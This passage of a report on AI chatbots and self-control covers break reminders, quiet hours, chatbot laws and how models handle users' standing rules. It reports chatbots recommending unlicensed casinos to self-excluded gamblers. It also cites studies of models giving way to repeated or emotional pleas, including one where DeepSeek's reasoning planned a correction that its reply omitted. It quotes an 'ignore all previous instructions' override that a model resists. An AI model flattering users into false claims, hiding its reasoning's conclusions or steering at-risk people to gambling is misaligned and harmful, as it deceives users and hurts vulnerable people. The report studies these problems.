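The reporters also did not measure how much the chatbots added to what a search engine already provides. Harriet easily found sites without a chatbot. A chatbot may matter most after the search, when the person hesitates. Some people in the Commission's focus groups had tried to research illegal sites before depositing money, because they feared losing it. Some chatbots in the investigation called such sites "secure and fast", which can remove that fear and, with it, one of the few remaining reasons to wait.

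This can happen even if the chatbot's provider gains nothing from gambling. Peigné and Portocarrero do not report that casinos paid for the recommendations. Paulo Dimas, who heads a Portuguese research organization called the Center for Responsible AI, told them that the recommendations come from training data. He says illegal casinos fill the internet with promotional pages, AI companies train their models on those pages, and the models learn to describe gambling in the same terms. If he is right, the casinos' advertising reaches self-excluders through the chatbot without its provider's agreement.

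A general assistant can therefore weaken a commitment device just by being helpful. If a user has blocked a casino or a companion app, the assistant makes the block easier to get around when it finds an alternative, and easier still when it says the alternative is trustworthy.

The differences between chatbots suggest that providers can reduce the problem, but someone who wants a way round a block can ask several chatbots and needs only one to answer. A careful assistant therefore does much less for people who keep asking than for those who ask once and give up. Similarly, Sweden's licensed casinos can turn away everyone on the register without stopping them from playing on a foreign site.

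Even a careful assistant would often be unable to detect that a user had committed not to gamble. A request for a casino outside GAMSTOP strongly suggests that the user is on the register, but chatbots also recommended unlicensed sites when asked about fast payouts, a request that gives no such sign. A licensed casino would learn that a customer had excluded themselves because it has to check the register, whereas a chatbot usually has only the information the user chooses to give it.

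## Limits and reminders in AI products

People who chat with ChatGPT or Claude for a long time may now see a message suggesting a break. Most limits in these products are soft commitments like this one, which a user can dismiss with one tap. The limits that stop a conversation are for teenagers.

### Reminders, blocks and a dashboard

| Feature | Trigger | What it does | On by default? | Who controls it | Hard or soft |
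|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT break reminder | A session that OpenAI considers long | Suggests a break; one tap continues the chat | Yes | OpenAI | Soft |
| ChatGPT quiet hours for teenagers | Times that a parent sets | Blocks ChatGPT | No | The parent, unless the teenager unlinks the accounts | Hard while the accounts are linked |
| Claude break reminder | A daily amount of time that the user sets | Suggests a break; the user can snooze or dismiss it | No | The user | Soft |
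| Claude quiet hours | Days and times that the user sets | Shows a notice with a "Continue" button | No | The user | Soft |
| Claude's Reflect dashboard | The user opens it | Shows past use | Available if Claude's memory is on | The user | Neither, because it restricts nothing |
| Character.AI cap for under-18s, late 2025 | Two hours of chat a day, later less | Stops the chat | Yes | Character.AI | Hard |

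OpenAI introduced its reminders in August 2025. The pop-up shown in OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reads "is this a good time for a break?" and has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither button is labeled as a way to end the session, so anyone who wants to stop still has to close the app. OpenAI planned to keep adjusting the reminders so that they would "feel natural and helpful", a standard that a reminder could meet even if people barely notice it.

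OpenAI chooses when its reminders appear, so the user hasn't committed to anything. Claude's reminders start from the user's own decision. Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* explains that users choose how much daily time should pass before a reminder, or which hours they want to keep free. If they open Claude during those hours, a notice reminds them that they set the time aside. "Neither is a hard lock", Anthropic adds, and users can remove either one in the settings. In Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment, by contrast, when participants loosened a limit, the change took effect only the next day.

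Reflect, which Anthropic launched in July 2026, shows people what they have used Claude for and when, over periods of up to a year. According to Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026), it launched without showing how much time people had spent, but would add this soon. Time spent may be the most useful figure for someone choosing a limit, since the phone users who predicted their use so accurately had just seen their recent average. Anthropic explains elsewhere that Claude creates the summary only when a user visits the page, so it will mostly reach people who are already wondering about their habits.

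The dashboard also includes a question about what users want to keep doing themselves and an option to discuss it with Claude. It may show suggestions for other Claude features. This could be good advice, but someone who came to consider using Claude less may end up in another conversation with it.

In July, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) announced more frequent break reminders for teenagers who spend a long time in ChatGPT, but did not specify how long. In August, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company began placing users in a separate teenage version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18.

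Only a parent can set quiet hours. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that parents can change some of the other controls by asking ChatGPT, but must use the settings menu for this one. A teenager can still unlink the two accounts at any time, in which case the parent is notified and loses control of the settings. The prospect of an awkward conversation may be enough to prevent this in some families but not in others. Opening a second account would be harder for a parent to notice, since no parent would be linked to it.

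Parents usually set quiet hours for their teenagers, which makes them a parental rule rather than a commitment device. But a teenager can send the invitation to link accounts, and could then ask the parent to block ChatGPT after eleven at night. Quiet hours would then be a commitment device, with the parent enforcing a limit the teenager chose. Adults can't make this arrangement with a friend. OpenAI's nearest feature for them, Trusted Contact, alerts a chosen person only if ChatGPT detects a serious concern about suicide.

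Character.AI, an app where people talk to AI characters, set the strictest limit. In October 2025 it capped chat for under-18s at two hours a day, as a step towards ending open-ended chat for them by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was responding at least partly to questions from regulators, and that it also faced several lawsuits. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, notes that teenagers can still use the app to make videos and stories, and that parents can see how much time their children spend there. The Decoder reports that the app has also added warnings against excessive use for its users in general.

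### Running out of messages

Many chatbots already lock people out for hours at a time. A user on a free plan who reaches the message quota has to wait, pay or go elsewhere. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, a paper on AI addiction and the loss of skills, point out that providers set these quotas to ration computing, so they depend on how much a user has cost the company. Someone analysing a long document may run out sooner than someone who has spent the whole evening on small talk.

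Quotas also differ from commitment devices because users can pay the provider to exceed them. Anthropic lets people buy extra usage and set up automatic purchases when their balance runs low, which removes a pause in which they might have stopped. It also lets them set a monthly spending cap, which could serve as a commitment device against overspending. Quotas can also discourage breaks. Anthropic advises people who want their allowance to last to finish long work in one sitting, because the first message after a break can use much more of the allowance.

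A quota can still become a commitment device if someone stays on the free plan because the quota limits their use. But a subscription removes the quota for a whole month. In the earlier example, the pull of an extra hour is 1.6 on an ordinary evening and 11.6 on a valuable one. If a subscription costs 10 points, the person will refuse it on ordinary evenings and buy it on the first valuable one. After that, no quota stops them on ordinary evenings, and they lose 4 points on each until the month ends.

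### What the law requires

New York was early to require regular notices. Since 5 November 2025, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (New York Legislature, 2025) has required companies that run AI companions to tell users of any age that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though this need not happen more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. It doesn't have to suggest a break. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the rule, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

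California's SB 243, signed on 13 October 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires break reminders only for users the company knows are minors. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires these reminders at least every three hours, and they must also state that the chatbot isn't human. People injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. It covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which leaves room for argument about whether it applies to general assistants such as ChatGPT.

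A much stricter California law followed within a year. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law as part of a package on social media and chatbots (Associated Press, *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids*, 2026). From 1 July 2027, the law requires companion chatbots to limit users under 18 by default to one hour per session and two hours a day (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Only a parent can change these limits, and they stay in place if no parent has linked an account.

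Adam's Law also restricts how the provider can respond to a limit. Companies must turn off push notifications for minors by default. They must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, or encouraging the child to get around parental controls. However, the daily cap covers only chatbots that belong to the same company, so a teenager with companion apps from three different companies could chat for six hours a day.

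The caps may also affect some adults, because a company that doesn't check ages must apply the children's protections to everyone. It may change the default limits only for users it actually knows to be adults.

Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's three-hour reminder for minors. The new law requires "usage reminders" but sets no interval for them. It also sets no start date for the deletion, and most California bills take effect the January after the governor signs them. If the deletion does too, the old reminder will disappear six months before the new caps begin.

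In 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies announced interim measures on human-like AI services. Chalkidis and Søgaard write that the measures include time quotas, assessments of mental risk and "reality" reminders, but that the exact scope is unclear.

The European Union's AI Act probably would not cover addiction to chatbots, because it bans intentional subliminal techniques and companies don't usually intend to addict people. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating how seven companies' chatbots affect children when Fortune wrote about Character.AI's cap. An investigation can lead to enforcement, but it doesn't require a company to offer a limit.

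Courts could pressure companies to change designs that no statute mentions. The March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google, in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, concerned social media design that induces compulsive use. A jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, so it creates no duty for chatbot companies. A chatbot user could make a similar argument, but would need to show that particular features caused the harm. Experiments such as De Freitas and colleagues' study of goodbyes might help, since they measure how much longer a single reply keeps people chatting. The lawsuits against Character.AI that Fortune describes involve a teenager's suicide and alleged psychological abuse, so they raise questions beyond how long people chatted. Companies might also cite their break reminders in court as proof that they warned people, which would give them a reason to offer reminders whether or not they work.

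### What a three-hour reminder can reach

OpenAI and Anthropic announced their reminders without reporting how many people stop when one appears, or whether those who stop come back ten minutes later. The companies could presumably count both. OpenAI has written that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked, and that the company also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. But people can return because ChatGPT is useful or because they can't leave it alone, so return visits can't show whether the reminders are helping.

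The laws won't produce much of this evidence either. From July 2027, companies covered by SB 243 must report how often they referred users to crisis services, but not how often users saw a reminder or took a break. Adam's Law requires independent compliance audits. The audit reports are confidential, but the attorney general will publish an annual report on them from 2028. An audit could confirm that a chatbot stops after an hour without showing that teenagers then spend less time with chatbots.

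Many users will never see a three-hour reminder. The Decoder reports that Character.AI's chief executive put average use at 80 minutes a day. But a few people may chat for much longer than the average. If nine people in ten chatted for 50 minutes and the tenth for 350, the average would still be 80 minutes, and the tenth person would see one reminder in nearly six hours of continuous chat.

If that person stopped for dinner after two hours and fifty minutes, they might never see a reminder. SB 243 requires the reminder during "continuing" interactions but doesn't define how long a pause has to be before the count starts again. Adam's Law avoids this problem by also counting total time per day. Its one-hour session limit is much more likely to affect ordinary users.

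The closest evidence on how people respond comes from the HabitLab browser extension. Its easy obstacles shortened Facebook visits only slightly, and its users often ended up with no obstacles at all. But those visits lasted minutes, and Facebook didn't talk to people while they decided whether to leave, so a reminder during a long conversation with an AI companion could work better or worse.

### Suggesting a break or enforcing one

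The main argument for reminders is that they do little harm when they interrupt something useful. Someone rehearsing for a job interview can dismiss the message and carry on. In the earlier example, an extra hour loses the person 4 points on an ordinary evening and gains them 6 on a valuable one. Suppose a reminder prevents the extra hour on one ordinary evening in ten and never on a valuable one, while a hard block prevents it every evening. The block does better if fewer than three evenings in eight are valuable. Above that share, the reminder does better, even though it fails on nine ordinary evenings in ten.

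A reminder may help Schelling's captives, who have only lost track of time, but Chalkidis and Søgaard doubt that reminders will help people with a serious problem. They compare reminders to the warnings on tobacco, alcohol and betting, which inform the public but do little to restrain people who are addicted. They also expect people to ignore reminders when circumstances such as economic pressure to overwork push them to rely on AI.

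For lonely users, the wording of a reminder might matter more than the interruption. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a survey by Marriott and Pitardi of almost 600 American users of AI friendship apps. Loneliness was linked to addiction but not directly to well-being, whereas users' relationship with the AI was linked to well-being but not to addiction. If those links are causal, reminding users that the companion isn't human could spoil the relationship they benefit from without reducing the loneliness that keeps them coming back. A survey can't establish that, but it is a good reason to test break reminders with and without a statement that the chatbot is a machine. California's SB 243 requires both messages together.

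Reminders can also be required instead of changes to the product. An earlier version of SB 243, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required companies to take reasonable steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbot more. The final law dropped these rules and kept the three-hour reminder. James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said pressure from the technology industry had "heavily watered down" the bill, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. His group had campaigned for a stronger one.

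But the reminder law didn't prevent stricter rules for long. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, also co-wrote Adam's Law, a bill that restored some limits on how chatbots encourage use, though only for minors. The state Senate had passed the bill 39–0 by the time it reached the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (*SB 1119*, 2026).

Chalkidis and Søgaard go beyond reminders and propose that chatbots enforce quotas based on time or content, shutting down when a user reaches them, at least for vulnerable people such as teenagers who use AI heavily. They point out that some models can already end a conversation to protect their own possible welfare, while users have no similar protection. They argue for regulation because they see no clear incentive for companies to adopt quotas, which would reduce traffic and potentially revenue.

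They have not tested quotas. They offer their technical proposals to start a discussion and call them "by no means adequate" on their own. Another is to train assistants to ask users questions instead of immediately giving answers. Its effects, they write, "have to be empirically assessed", and the same is true of quotas.

An enforced quota would limit even people who dismiss every reminder. But it would also cut short evenings of valuable use, and a quota at one company would send some users to another, just as gamblers barred from licensed casinos turned to foreign ones. A quota based on content would also require someone to decide which conversations are bad for the user, and the provider is the one with access to them.

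For adults, a compromise would be a cap that users choose and can raise only from the next day. Unlike an imposed quota, this would be a commitment device, and the phone experiment suggests that many people would keep such a cap if a survey helped them set it. Companies have already built the main parts, since Claude's break reminder counts a user's daily time and message quotas stop the chat.

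## Telling an AI assistant in advance how to treat you

A cap limits how long people use an AI system. Because an assistant understands ordinary language, people can also give it rules about how to behave, which they can't do with a poker machine. Examples include "do not flatter me", "recommend no purchases" and "end the chat at eleven even if I object". But the assistant also takes later instructions, so someone who sets a rule on Sunday can cancel it on Tuesday night when they are in a different mood.

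### From a saved sentence to a reply

The user types a standing instruction into a settings page or asks the assistant to remember it, and the provider stores it as text. When a conversation starts, the provider's software adds this text to the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it replies, including the provider's own instructions and the conversation so far. The instruction doesn't change the model itself, and it is one of many passages in the context. To follow the eleven o'clock rule, the model also needs to know the time and be able to close the chat. If it can't close the chat, it can only suggest that the user go to bed.

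The outcome then depends on how the model ranks the instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, puts fixed rules first, followed by OpenAI's messages to the model, instructions from the product's developer, the user's instructions, and defaults that the context can override. When two instructions have the same rank, the later one overrides the earlier one. Sunday's rule and Tuesday's request both come from the user, so Tuesday's request takes precedence unless the provider gives saved rules special protection.

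The same rule is much harder for the user to override if someone else sets it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has told the model to act as an algebra tutor and give hints instead of answers. A student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints, because the developer's instructions take priority over the student's. A friend could likewise build a version of the assistant with the eleven o'clock rule in the developer's instructions and keep the password. The user could still open the ordinary assistant in another tab, so the rule would work only if the effort of doing that put them off.

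A rule that the user states only once, at the start of a chat, may also disappear, and the user may not notice. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT can't process all of a very long conversation, so the software shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts.

### Pleading at eleven o'clock

Suppose someone has saved the eleven o'clock rule. One night, while they are describing a quarrel with their sister, the assistant tells them it is eleven and says goodnight. They reply that the rule was for ordinary nights, that tonight was awful, and that they won't sleep if they stop now.

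The plea takes precedence by rank and date, but the rule includes the words "even if I object", so the person expected a message like this and asked the assistant to disregard it. OpenAI tells its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. It also lets them push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests, while respecting the user's "final decisions". A model that followed this guidance would probably remind the person of the rule, ask whether tonight is really an exception, and carry on if they insisted.

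The rule is therefore a soft commitment. In the earlier example, the pull of an extra hour was 1.6 points. If typing a second plea takes 0.1 points of effort and ignoring one's own rule causes 0.5 points of embarrassment, the person stays for the extra hour, because the two add up to only 0.6 points.

A firmer assistant would not always be better, because on some evenings the plea is true and the conversation is worth having. The person could list exceptions on Sunday, such as a job interview the next day, but the assistant would usually have to take their word for it. A provider could instead close the chat at eleven however persuasive the plea, delay any change to the rule until the next day, and keep emergency help available.

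### What the companies ask of their models

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written that their models should serve users' longer-term interests. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its models to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. They write that Claude should not encourage any reliance on itself except the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. A standing instruction can tell the model directly which kinds of reliance the person doesn't want.

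Askell and colleagues also want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and they warn against paternalism. At eleven o'clock, respect for the person's decisions favours granting the plea, even though the person would endorse the rule on reflection. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, but that doesn't settle the conflict, because a trusted friend might either say goodnight or stay up.

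Another of their principles is that Claude should be more careful with requests to unlock unusual behaviour than with requests to be more cautious. The rule could count as a request for caution, but the plea to drop it doesn't unlock anything unusual, because chatting after eleven is Claude's default.

OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue or sell upgrades for their own sake. If a user who is short of money and needs only light help asks about a paid plan, the model should say the free plan may be enough. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that OpenAI intends to optimize responses for the user's benefit and not for "non-beneficial time-on-site". Someone has to judge which time is beneficial, and a user who has set an eleven o'clock rule has already judged the time after eleven.

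OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes concerning teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits, among other topics, but no change to which instructions take priority. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released a set of tests that measure how well models follow the Model Spec. Such tests could include a user who sets a rule and later begs the model to drop it.

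### Forgetting the rule

A model can stop following a user's rule even if the user never pleads for an exception. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, using real users' instructions to chatbots about the form of replies, such as avoiding pronouns. It tested ten models that anyone can download and one commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. When the user gave one instruction at the start, the share of replies that followed it fell by 26% on average by the last turn. Gemini did best, with a fall of at most 12%.

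More rules made this worse. The average fall was 38% with three instructions at the start and 63% when the user added them one at a time. Someone with three rules, such as ones about flattery, purchases and bedtime, probably added each one when the problem came up.

When the user replaced an old instruction with a new one, the models did about as well as at the start. This is convenient for most purposes, but it suggests that models follow recent instructions best. If a user pleads at eleven o'clock for the assistant to ignore an earlier instruction, the plea is the more recent instruction, so the model may follow it.

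Providers can reduce this kind of forgetting, for instance by repeating the rule before every reply. *DIAL* (2026) describes a method that steers a model at every word it writes, so the steering depends less on the model's attention to an old instruction. The effect still weakened over ten turns, but training on longer conversations raised the score at the tenth turn from 0.75 to at least 1.33. Of the ten models tested for *One Battle After Another* (2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored two to three times as high as the next best at following instructions through long conversations. Forgetting may therefore be a minor problem in the best current assistants.

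### Giving way

A model can also abandon its position without losing track of it. In each scene of *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026), 60 models from 13 companies received the same four messages, regardless of their replies. In one scene the user insists that 5 × 9 is 54, and in another the user wants a doctor's note for a sick day they didn't take. Newer models gave way less often than older ones.

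The scene most like the eleven o'clock plea involves a nursing student who wants to drop out in the last semester to run an online shop. After the model warns against this twice, the student asks, "Can you just be happy for me?" The models gave way in 83% of these runs, mostly by taking back the warning without endorsing the plan. Every GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 model gave way both times. So did Claude Opus 5.5, although the other recent Claude models held firm.

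In the six scenes that Parikh added later, including this one, Anthropic's models gave way in 7% of runs, xAI's in 12%, OpenAI's in 38%, Google's in 44% and Meta's in 58%. Parikh selected scenes on which models disagreed and ran each only twice per model, so these figures are not rates for ordinary use.

Giving way is sometimes right. As Parikh points out, a reasonable person might also warn the student twice and then offer some warmth. The case for it is stronger with a standing instruction, because the user wrote the rule and may withdraw it, whereas Parikh chose the positions the models were supposed to hold.

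A determined person might also send more than four messages. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who argued for up to 25 turns and adapted to each reply. Half of the 200 conversations with each model began with a question that assumed something false, and the other half with one that assumed a stereotype. The table shows how often each commercial model ended up asserting the user's view.

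| Model | False assumption, by turn 5 | False assumption, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false assumptions include a few cases (2% to 8%) in which the model didn't give the correct answer to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, though a human who checked 100 of the judgements agreed with 88.

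Emotional appeals worked best, weakening the model's position in 44% of the turns that used them. For models that make their written reasoning available, Tang and colleagues found that the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the replies where the models gave in. In one conversation about how traffic lights detect cars, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply omitted the correction.

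Repeating the rule to the model is therefore not enough. Someone who only wants to finish a story may give up after one refusal, but someone who is lonely and upset may keep pleading, and models are most likely to give in to emotional pleas. An assistant enforcing a bedtime would do better to answer once and close the chat, because each further reply gives the person another chance to talk it out of the rule.

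### A second AI to watch the first

People can also get help from a separate system outside the conversation they want to limit. Choi, Kim and colleagues built such an assistant in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2026). The user types an intention, such as "study", and answers up to two questions about it. Every two seconds, a language model compares the user's screen with the intention. If the two don't match for four seconds, the assistant shows a polite pop-up asking whether the user wants to return to the task, and repeats it every 30 seconds until the user does.

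Twenty-two students and job seekers spent one week with the assistant, one with a simpler app that repeated their intention every 25 minutes, and one with an app that only recorded what they did. They were off task 10.4% of the time with the assistant and 16.6% with the reminder app, a difference of just under three minutes in an average 46-minute session.

Even this may be an overestimate, because a language model measured time off task with the same kind of score that triggered the pop-ups. Participants' own ratings of how well they kept to their intention also rose, but only from 4.23 to 4.44 out of 5. Nine of the 22 complained that the assistant disrupted their work.

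The assistant's main advantage over a time limit is that it can judge what someone is doing within an app. One person Choi and colleagues interviewed beforehand had to turn off a blocker to study on YouTube, then got distracted there. An assistant could leave someone alone while they use a chatbot to rehearse for an interview, and speak up when the conversation turns to gossip.

The pop-ups were easy to dismiss because people interviewed beforehand had asked for gentle notifications. But *SwitchTube* cites research finding that users expect stricter tools to work better. People may want a gentle tool because it is easy to ignore, which also makes it less effective.

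### A gatekeeper that asks why

An AI assistant could also ask people for a reason before it opens an app. No trial of such an AI gatekeeper appears to have been published, but simpler versions have been tested. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes a six-week study of One Sec, which makes people wait briefly when they open an app and then lets them turn back. Among 280 participants, it cut the number of times they actually opened the apps by 57%. One Sec doesn't use AI or judge people's reasons, so an AI gatekeeper would have to do better than this to justify using AI.

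*What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) describes two tools. Type-Out has people type a statement such as "I value self-control" when they open an app, and MindShift uses a language model to fit its messages to the user's state of mind. Neither tool requires a judgment about whether an excuse is good enough.

A gatekeeper that judged reasons well would be worth having. In the earlier example, with one evening in five valuable, a hard block gained the person 2 points an evening on average. A gatekeeper that always let them in on valuable evenings and never on ordinary ones would gain them 3.2, because it would save 4 points on four evenings in five. If they talked their way past it on a share r of ordinary evenings, it would gain them

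3.2 × (1 − r)

This is more than 2 as long as r is below 0.375, so the gatekeeper does better than the block if it accepts a bad excuse on fewer than three ordinary evenings in eight. The gatekeeper may manage that in the first week. But the user will learn which excuses work, and the experiments on pushback suggest that persistence works too. Allowing only one request an evening would limit persistence, but the user could still get through with a well-chosen lie.

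The assistant that Choi and colleagues tested can also be persuaded. If users mark an alert as wrong and explain why, the system writes itself a note to treat similar activity more leniently, and it can keep the correction for a day. Of the 161 alerts users commented on, they marked 50 as wrong, and many of those probably were. But someone could use the same button to get the system to accept a companion chatbot as part of their studies. They could also enter "relax with my companion" as their intention. The system would then treat work messages as the distraction, because its designers deliberately support rest as a goal.

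A third kind of helper could flag manipulation, for instance by labeling a chatbot's promise of one more thing as a trick to keep the user talking. There appears to be no published trial of such a tool either. The shopping experiment gives some reason to doubt that labels would work, since most people who knew the chatbot was promoting certain books still chose one of them. A label also may not remove the curiosity that the promise arouses. Deleting the promise before the user saw it might work better, but the user would have to trust the helper to edit their conversations.

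### When the novelty goes

Any helper that relies on messages may lose its effect as people get used to them. He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, studied this with exercise. They made videos that put each participant's face on the body of a fitter person doing wall-sits and crunches. Participants watched the videos before doing the exercises, while a control group received only ordinary instructions.

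In a first, one-week study with 28 people, the videos improved performance in crunches but not reliably in wall-sits. Motivational messages in a clone of the participant's own voice had no reliable effect, and some participants found them funny or distracting. The second study tested only the videos, for 28 days. In the last week, the video group's improvement since the first day was still larger than the control group's, by 31 percentage points for wall-sits and 28 for crunches. But the video group gained most of this lead early, and after about two weeks the two groups were improving at similar rates. One participant said he had lost interest because the videos were so repetitive.

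This is mildly encouraging for AI helpers, but only 15 of the 31 participants remained at the end. Exercise also makes people stronger, so early enthusiasm can have a lasting benefit even after the videos become dull. Resisting a chatbot for two weeks may not make the third week easier. A tired user can learn to dismiss a pop-up without reading it, whereas a chat that closes at eleven doesn't depend on the user staying interested.

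### Who pays the helper

Choi and colleagues interviewed 22 participants, of whom 14 were positive about using the assistant if it were released, but only six were positive about paying for it. If users won't pay, someone else has to, and the companies best placed to offer such an assistant for free are those that already provide people's AI assistants, phones and video sites. A company that charged users for it would have a different problem, since it would lose a customer whenever someone no longer needed the assistant.

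The research assistant had no product to sell, but it ran on Google's Gemini model. Google also owns YouTube, which participants named as a distraction. There is no sign that this affected the results. But a small company that builds a helper on another company's model depends on that company for prices, terms of use and the model's behaviour. The model's owner may also sell the chatbot that the user wants to limit.

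Such a helper also has to see much of what its user does. The research assistant sent screenshots to the cloud. Despite safeguards such as masking sensitive details before storage, about half the participants had privacy concerns, and one turned the assistant off when making payments. Choi and colleagues suggest using a small model that runs on the user's device. This would also make the helper less dependent on a large provider, though a small model might be easier to fool.

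Some participants became fond of the assistant and compared it to a parent, a secretary or a friend. Choi and colleagues warn that people could become attached to such a system or rely on it too much. A helper with no chat window would avoid some of this, and the user couldn't plead with it.

A conflict of interest can also arise within a single assistant. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) describe agents that can make purchases with a card the user has stored. A user who tells ChatGPT to recommend no purchases is therefore relying on a company that also offers a way to buy things. OpenAI's rule against pursuing revenue should help, but the user can get firmer protection by not storing a card. The assistant may still recommend something, but the user will have to fetch their card before buying it.

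## What happens when people try to stop using chatbots

Several studies from 2026 describe what happens when people stop using chatbots or try to. One is a randomized experiment, and the others draw on diaries, a patient's case and Reddit posts.

### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants. They recruited people who had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 of the 625 participants to abstain for 14 days and the other 319, the control group, to abstain for one day. They included the one-day break so that the control group would be less likely to guess the expected result or drop out.

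Few participants treated ChatGPT as a companion. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

The longer break reduced loneliness compared with the one-day break (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). Here β is a regression coefficient, not the present-bias weight. It gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary. The p-value means that a gap at least this large would appear about 3% of the time if the longer break made no difference. The effect is small, enough to move someone from being lonelier than half of the participants to being lonelier than about 46% of them. The estimate is also imprecise, because Zhao and colleagues planned their study to detect an effect three times as large.

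People on the longer break met more people in person and felt more supported. Some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. But when participants described their social lives during the break, about as many reported little or no change (42%) as reported an improvement. Their mood, general well-being and time spent working did not measurably change. The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* points out, however, that they may have got less work done in that time or done it less well.

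Two weeks after participants could use AI again, the gap in loneliness was larger (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). Only 442 people answered this survey, and the researchers analysed it with a different statistical model, so the gap may not really have grown.

### Paid to stay away

Participants installed a browser extension that blocked 36 AI sites and checked their recent ChatGPT conversations, including those on other devices. The researchers also asked them whether they had used any AI. People in the long-break group earned an $80 bonus if they complied, while the control group received $5.71.

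Of the 306 people assigned to the longer break, 263 completed the final survey. Of those, 214 had complied fully, which is 81% of those who finished and 70% of everyone assigned. In the control group, 237 people finished, and 20 of them had not managed even one day. The true compliance rates may be lower, since people could have used a different chatbot on their phones and not admitted it.

In the control group, 26% of people dropped out, compared with 14% in the long-break group, probably because the control group had less money to gain. If the most sociable people in the control group were the ones who left, the experiment would exaggerate the benefit of a longer break. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after reweighting the data to account for dropout, but reweighting corrects only for differences they had recorded.

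At the follow-up, the long-break group reported using AI less than the control group did. The ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared don't clearly confirm this. In those records, the long-break group used ChatGPT for about 68 minutes less over two weeks (about five minutes a day) than before the experiment, but this change was not reliably different from the control group's. In Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment, by contrast, recorded use stayed lower for weeks after the payments ended.

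The experiment shows what stopping does to people who accept money to stop, but not whether people can bind themselves. The researchers chose the length of the break and the strength of the block. They also excluded anyone who wanted more than $40 a week, which probably ruled out some of the most attached users. And ChatGPT had no chance to talk anyone out of the break unless they broke the rules. (OpenAI helped fund the participants' pay but had no role in the design or analysis.)

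Researchers could study commitment by offering the same extension without payment and recording how many people install it, how strict they make it and how long they keep it. No published study appears to have done this with chatbot users.

### Work that waits

Zhao and colleagues doubt that giving up AI completely is practical or desirable, given how useful it can be. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with diaries from ten frequent users in South Korea, who were asked to go without AI chatbots for four working days in return for about $48. Anyone who found this too hard could install a blocker. The researchers excluded an eleventh person who had not followed the rules.

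One participant put work off until the study was over. Another said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment that week. Participants worried about bothering colleagues with questions, although some who asked found people more helpful than AI. Several felt that the work they did without AI was more their own.

Laibson observed that colleges and employers often impose useful restrictions that people would not have requested, but one participant in this study had a professor who told him to use AI to get paperwork over with. A permanent block would probably fail the first time an important task came up, because people can postpone work for four days but not for a year. Someone who wants fewer late-night chats may do better with a block that doesn't apply during working hours.

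### Deleting and reinstalling

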